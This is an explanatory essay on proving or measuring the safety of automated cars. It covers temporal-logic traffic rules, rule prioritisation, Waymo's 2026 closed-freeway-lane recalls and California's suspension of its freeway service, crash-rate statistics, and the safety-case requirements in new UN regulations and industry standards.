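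The team covered rules about measurable things, including speed limits, stopping, reversing, and the corridor that drivers must leave for emergency vehicles in slow traffic. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) then covered junctions. Together these rules make up a useful but small part of a code with about fifty sections.

Other parts of traffic law are harder to translate into formulas. The first section of the German code requires constant caution and mutual consideration from every road user, which no list of distances and speeds can capture. The code also forbids hard braking without a compelling reason. A formula can count a braking vehicle ahead as a reason, but someone must also add a child running towards the kerb, a ball rolling into the road, and any other reason a court would accept.

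For some rules the formula is easy and its terms are hard. Keeping out of closed lanes takes one line:

$$\Box\big(\text{closed}(\ell) \;\to\; \neg\,\text{in}(\ell)\big)$$

The car must never be in a closed lane, but whether a lane is closed may depend on cones, a sign several hundred metres back, a flashing arrow on a lorry, or the position of a police car. If the software misinterprets any of these, its check of the rule can pass while the car drives through roadworks. Police instructions can be misinterpreted too, although the German rule that an officer's directions take priority over all other traffic rules is simple to write down.

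### Rules that conflict

Rules can also conflict. A car may have to cross a solid line to get past a broken-down lorry. If the specification forbids both crossing the line and blocking the road, the car has no permitted move.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy, 2019) proposes ranking driving rules by priority in a "rulebook". Each rule is a function that measures how badly a trajectory violates it. To compare two trajectories, the planner starts with the most important rule and moves down only if they tie. The order can be partial, so designers don't have to rank every pair of rules, but then some pairs of trajectories can't be ranked either.

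When rules are ranked by importance, the guarantee is that the car will break a rule only if every available plan would break that rule at least as badly or break a more important one. For a generative policy, the available plans are those in the batch of samples.

Strict rankings of rules can also give bad answers when the top rule uses a continuous measure. Suppose a lorry on a motorway is drifting slightly towards the automated car, and cones close off the lane on the other side.

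| Plan | Predicted collision risk | Distance in closed lane | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake and stay in lane | 0.010% | 0 m | 3 m/s² |
| Move between the cones | 0.008% | 200 m | 0 m/s² |

If collision risk ranks first, the car drives into the roadworks to avoid an extra risk of 2 in 100,000. A designer can prevent this by counting any risk below 0.05 per cent as zero. The plans then tie on collision risk, so the planner applies the rule about closed lanes and brakes. But the designer must judge how much danger justifies breaking the law to set that threshold, and proving that the planner follows the ranking does not prove that the judgement is right. The prediction may also be wrong about the closed lane, where people could be working on foot.

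### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's driverless taxis encountered both difficulties on American freeways in 2026. On 11 and 19 April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo described both episodes in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it submitted to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, when it recalled 3,871 cars.

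After each episode, Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving. In June, the company updated the software to recognise construction zones better, weigh them more heavily against other hazards, and slow down when the car might be in one. It also made it easier for remote staff to help. Every driverless car had the update by 29 June. Waymo says it began returning to freeways on 25 June, while Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, described the cars as just starting to return in late July.

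The problem came back in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to the recall documents that Rivers describes. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get round a traffic break, in which police drive slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic, and went briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, says the three cars entered the closure on 5 November, but KQED's account puts this in the following week.

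On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, told KQED that the department considered the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. He added that the new incidents followed the restrictions and corrective measures of the spring.

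To get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has since stopped driverless freeway rides in its other cities too, although it still tests there with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November, it filed a new recall over closed lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy. At the end of the month, Rivers reported that keeping the cars off freeways was still the only remedy.

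### Driving without collisions in the wrong lane

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents. Going by that record, the cars met a specification that only forbids collisions, so a proof that they would meet it would not have kept them out of the closed lanes. The US *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* allows the spacing in feet between cones along a closed lane to be up to twice the speed limit in miles per hour, which is 110 feet, or 34 metres, at 55 mph. A program that checks only for collisions would treat two such cones as small obstacles with plenty of room between them.

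Entering a closed lane can also undermine the proof that the car won't collide, because the proof's assumptions may not hold there. A designer might reasonably assume that everything nearby on an open freeway is a vehicle moving forwards, but in a construction zone people work on foot, and lorries reverse or pull out slowly. The DMV based its explanation on the danger to workers rather than on any crash.

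The incidents show less about how to fix the problem, because the published reasons are vague. In its report on the spring incidents, Waymo says its system gave other freeway hazards too much priority, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both, and it leaves the field for the defect's cause blank. These explanations call for different remedies. If the software failed to recognise the closure, a formally proved checker using the same perception would have approved the plan. If the software recognised the closure but ranked another hazard above it, as in the lorry example, a checker with a better ranking could have rejected the plan.

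The accounts by Rivers and Claims Journal describe what the cars did in the autumn incidents but give no technical cause, so it is impossible to tell whether the generative model proposed a bad manoeuvre when better ones were available, or whether Waymo's validation layer lacked the rule, misjudged the scene or allowed an exception. Calculating a failure rate from the eleven incidents would also require the number of closures the cars passed correctly.

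### Waiting until the signal ends

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, over intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. The recall came after a collision in which, Claims Journal reports, a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

Temporal logic makes the difficulty easier to see. An order to stop does not apply only while the car can see the gesture. It lasts until the officer releases the car:

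$$\Box\big(\text{stop signal} \;\to\; (\text{stopped}\ \ \mathcal{U}\ \ \text{release})\big)$$

The operator $\mathcal{U}$ means "until". A car that checks only the current camera image will treat a hidden officer as absent and may set off. To satisfy the formula, the car has to remember the order and distinguish a release from a van blocking its view. It also needs a sensible response if the officer walks away without releasing it, because the formula would keep it at the intersection forever.

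The rule for school buses is similar, but it is clearer about when the driver may go. American drivers generally have to stop for a bus with flashing red lights and wait until it turns them off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo updated the software, but most of the violations that regulators are now examining happened after the update, according to Claims Journal. The law is short and the signals are designed to be conspicuous, so a formal rule seems feasible, but the proof would still depend on the car detecting the lights every time.

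Authorities can make some rules easier to follow by sending cars the information directly. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that the automated vehicle regulations California adopted in April 2026 let local officials use geofencing, a digital boundary on a map, to keep the vehicles out of an area during an emergency. With a similar boundary around planned roadworks, a car could identify a closed lane without interpreting cones, as long as the crew closed the lane it had announced. A police traffic break is harder to handle this way because it starts without notice and moves along the road with the patrol car.

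## Whether safety has to be proved or can be measured

Some engineers would rather measure safety than prove it, because a proof doesn't cover failures outside its assumptions. Drivers brake harder than the model allows, sensors miss cyclists, and designers forget rules. A crash record reflects all of these failures, because it includes crashes whatever their cause. These engineers think that if a fleet has driven far enough with few enough crashes, it doesn't matter much whether anyone can prove that it is safe.

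Waiting for a proof also has a downside, since people go on crashing in the meantime. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that found that releasing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's own fleet provides the main evidence for this view. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published differences and percentages imply these counts:

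| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The difference is too large to be due to luck. Three crashes give a 95 per cent upper confidence limit of 8.8 for the long-run average over the same distance, which would still be 85 per cent below the human figure.

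The improvement varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent below the benchmark, but rear-end crashes, which made up 88 of the 183 crashes, were only 48 per cent below it. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and does not separate those in which its car was hit from behind, so the figures can't show whether hard braking, which many safety filters rely on, contributes to rear-end crashes.

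### How the human benchmark is built

The benchmark uses police crash records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The benchmark varies greatly by location, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates range only from 0.52 to 0.86 across the five areas.

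The human and Waymo rates both count crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile. A collision between two ordinary cars counts twice in the human rate because the total mileage includes both cars' miles. Counting crashes for people but crashed vehicles for Waymo would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it should.

People also do not report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, according to a national estimate, so Waymo raises the injury benchmark to compensate. Without this adjustment, the 82 per cent reduction would be about 74 per cent. Waymo does not make this adjustment to the airbag and serious-injury benchmarks, which if anything makes its advantage in those rows look smaller.

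It is harder to decide which human drivers to compare Waymo with. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If a sober and attentive driver had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would be 64 per cent lower than that driver's. Waymo uses a model of such a driver in its simulations, but says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive people because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

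The closest thing to an outside check is a comparison of insurance claims that the reinsurer Swiss Re did with Waymo. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

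Waymo's involvement means this analysis is not fully independent. Outsiders can repeat the main comparison because the crash data come from federally required reports and Waymo publishes its mileage, but they have to trust Waymo's count of the miles.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Deaths are much harder to measure than injuries. Suppose a fleet has a death rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without a death is about $e^{-\lambda n}$. To rule out a rate of $\lambda$ or more at 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be no more than 5 per cent, so

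$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3.0}{\lambda}$$

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. The rate has changed since then. With the federal estimate for 2024, about 1.20, the answer is 250 million miles. These distances apply only if nobody dies:

| Deaths in the fleet's crashes | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed at 1.20 per 100 million |
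|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 250 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 395 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 525 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 646 million |

A good fleet can fail the shortest version of the test by bad luck. A fleet with a true death rate 80 per cent below the 2024 figure would have only a 55 per cent chance of driving 250 million miles without a death, but an 87 per cent chance of having no more than two deaths over 525 million miles.

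Passing would show only that the fleet is no worse than average. Estimating its death rate to within 20 per cent would take about $96/\lambda$ miles, over which about 96 people would die. If the fleet is about as dangerous as human drivers, that is 8.8 billion miles at Kalra and Paddock's rate and 8 billion at the 2024 rate.

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. A rough calculation from its three crashes with serious injury or death puts the upper limit on its rate of fatal crashes, at 95 per cent confidence, at 1.1 per 100 million miles if none was fatal and 2.9 if all three were. These limits hold only if the records are complete, and Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it cannot get the police report in time. The US rate is only a loose comparison, because it counts deaths rather than crashed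 vehicles and covers every kind of road.

### Changing software and chosen roads

The calculation assumes that the fleet stays the same while it collects the miles. Sataua quotes Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT's AgeLab, who cautions that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so today's technology may differ from what drove many of those miles. Reimer also thinks that matching human drivers is only a starting point, and that automated cars have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand.

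Waymo replies that safety researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology, as in studies of automatic emergency braking that combine systems from several manufacturers. Recent miles also make up a growing share of Waymo's total. This is a reasonable defence of using the average, but the average could hide a bad update for a while.

How long it stays hidden depends on the kind of harm. For each kind of crash, the next table shows how far a new release would have to drive without one to show that its rate is below the human rate. The last column assumes a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week.

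| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Crash-free miles needed | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1.4 days |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 3.3 days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 3.6 weeks |
| Death | 0.012 | 250 million | 62 weeks |

A large fleet can therefore detect a serious increase in ordinary injury crashes within days or weeks. This partly answers the objection, although people are exposed to the new software while the company collects the data. It doesn't establish whether deaths have increased, because the ratio between minor and severe crashes can change. Serious crashes make up 5.7 per cent of injury crashes in the human benchmark but only 1.6 per cent of Waymo's. A new release could push Waymo's share back towards the human level without much change in the total number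 of injury crashes.

Waymo's comparison also excludes freeways, because the company has driven too few miles on them, and the cities where it currently operates get little snow. A 71 per cent reduction in injury crashes on surface streets in Phoenix is therefore weak evidence about safety on freeways or in snow. The comparison adjusts for location but not for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

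Even in a familiar city, an average crash rate can hide a weakness in one rare situation. Suppose a car meets a certain kind of roadworks once in a million miles. In 271 million miles the fleet would meet it 271 times, and if no car crashed there, the chance of a crash at each encounter could still be as high as 1.1 per cent. The spring closed-lane incidents do not appear in these crash rates because nobody crashed, and a proof that only rules out collisions would miss them too.

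The record also reflects the combined performance of the generative model, the validation layer that checks its plans, and the remote staff who help in ambiguous situations. Nobody outside Waymo can tell from it how often the validation layer prevented a crash. Waymo's results are therefore good evidence that a generative policy can drive well with an outside check, but they show almost nothing about how the policy would drive without one.

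### Simulated miles

A company can test a new release in simulation before it reaches the road. Waymo reports that it uses an automated critic to look for bad driving in tens of billions of simulated miles as well as on the road. The simulated traffic reacts to the car, and engineers can repeat a rare event, such as a vehicle cutting across three freeway lanes, as often as they like.

Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with its own software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Obeying the speed limit was probably enough to prevent some crashes in the first role, which makes that result less impressive. The second result is a better test of how the car handles someone else's mistake.

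But a simulator is a model, so measurements made in one depend on its assumptions, which is the same weakness that proponents of the statistical view see in proofs. In the following-distance example, a car that kept a gap of 40.4 metres would never hit a simulated car that braked at up to 8 m/s², however many miles were simulated. On the road it could hit a car that braked at 10 m/s². Simulating more miles reduces the error from chance but not the error from a wrong assumption.

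Engineers can check a simulator by running the same situation on a test track or comparing its predictions with recorded traffic. This works well for common events. The simulator is hardest to check for the rare events that make simulation necessary, because there are few real cases to compare with.

### What regulators and standards require

In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems, in two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle before sale. The official notice from the United Nations (2026) gives governments six months from 30 July to object, so the regulation is not in force in December 2026. It could take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. UN News'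 *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had projected that the new rules would take effect in about a month.

The other text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, has no direct legal force. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country that signed the second treaty, including the United States, is expected to begin adopting all or part of such a regulation into its own law. A country can decline if it gives its reasons.

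Neither text requires a formal proof. Both centre on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and report on how the cars perform after release. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, a co-chair of the drafting group says that the rules rely more on these elements than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

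The rules address the validity of simulation by requiring manufacturers to justify their tools. An amendment proposed in June, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require them to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, objected that the draft's simulation requirements covered even the qualifications of individual staff but did not specify how much validation is enough.

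The required safety level is a "competent and careful human driver". This is stricter than Waymo's benchmark of all drivers, and much harder to measure. The Alliance complained that the draft defined no baseline, and Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, also asked for objective criteria. Under proposed guidance published by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers can compare the car with a model driver, assess its behaviour directly, or combine approaches, with no presumption that any option is better.

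According to the Alliance, one provision of the draft required that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". This comes close to a formal specification, and it is also the aim of Mobileye's RSS model. The Alliance called this unachievable because sensors can be blocked, other people behave unpredictably, and cars need distance to stop. A proof would handle these problems by stating assumptions about them. The Alliance wanted regulators to require the absence of unreasonable risk instead, which would allow some collisions.

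The European Union already takes a mixed approach in its approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It sets performance requirements and tests, and requires manufacturers to show in documentation that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks.

Industry standards call for similar arguments. ISO 26262 covers faults, and ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) considers both insufficient for highly automated cars and adds two newer documents. One of them, UL 4600, specifies what a safety case for an autonomous product must address but leaves the choice of technology to the developer. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, calls for an argument, supported by evidence, that AI components in road vehicles are safe enough for their task. Neither UL 4600 nor ISO/PAS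 8800 requires a formal proof.

Waymo also uses a safety case. Before each release, the company uses it and the internal process behind it to decide whether the cars are "safe enough". Waymo says its crash statistics are not meant to establish this, and treats them as a later check on whether the process worked.

### Where a proof could count

A safety case breaks one large claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For a generative policy with a proved checker, part of it might look like this:

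| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The sensors detect every relevant object, within a stated error | Road data and track tests |
| Other road users stay within the assumed limits | Measurements of traffic |
| The car brakes and steers as the model says | Track tests |
| The checker's rules cover the laws that apply | Legal review and monitoring |
| If all of this holds, no accepted plan makes the car cause a collision | Formal proof |

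The proof supports only the claim in the last row, but if it is correct, the car can cause a collision only when at least one of the other claims fails. The rate of such collisions is therefore no higher than the sum of the rates at which those claims fail. If the sensors miss an important object once in 5 million miles, another driver exceeds the limits at a critical moment once in 10 million miles, and the remaining claims always hold, the car causes at most 0.3 collisions per million miles.

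Engineers can measure these failures without waiting for deaths. They need 15 million miles without a missed object to show that the sensors miss fewer than one object per 5 million miles, compared with 250 million miles without a death to show that a fleet is no deadlier than average. They can also measure dangerous braking by other drivers when nobody crashes.

The remaining step is to estimate how often such failures are fatal. A rate of 0.3 collisions per million miles is 25 times the US death rate. If one in 50 of these collisions were fatal, the car would cause 0.6 fatal collisions per 100 million miles, about half the US death rate. The proof doesn't establish the share of collisions that are fatal, so engineers would have to estimate it from crash data or simulation. They could use a conformal margin to allow for errors in predicted motion, but they would have to include the margin's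 own failure rate in the calculation.

As with any checker outside the policy, developers can retrain the policy without redoing the proof. They can also reuse most of the measurements, although other people may react differently if the car's driving changes.

A reviewer still has to look for claims that are missing or false. *Assurance 2.0*, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, includes this search in the safety case by adding "defeaters", which are specific reasons to doubt a claim. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies the method to cars. For the fourth row of the table, a defeater might be that the checker has no rule for lanes closed by cones. The manufacturer would then have to add the rule, show that the car never drives near such lanes, or openly accept the risk.

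It also matters who reviews the evidence. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly steps in after the cars are on the road. Consumer Reports warned that without independent assessment, a safety case could become a company's unreviewed claim that its own product is safe. A computer can check a formal proof regardless of who wrote it, but the assumptions in the other rows need a reviewer with access to the company's data. Consumer Reports also wants companies to report miles driven along with crashes, because crash counts alone aren't enough to calculate a crash rate.
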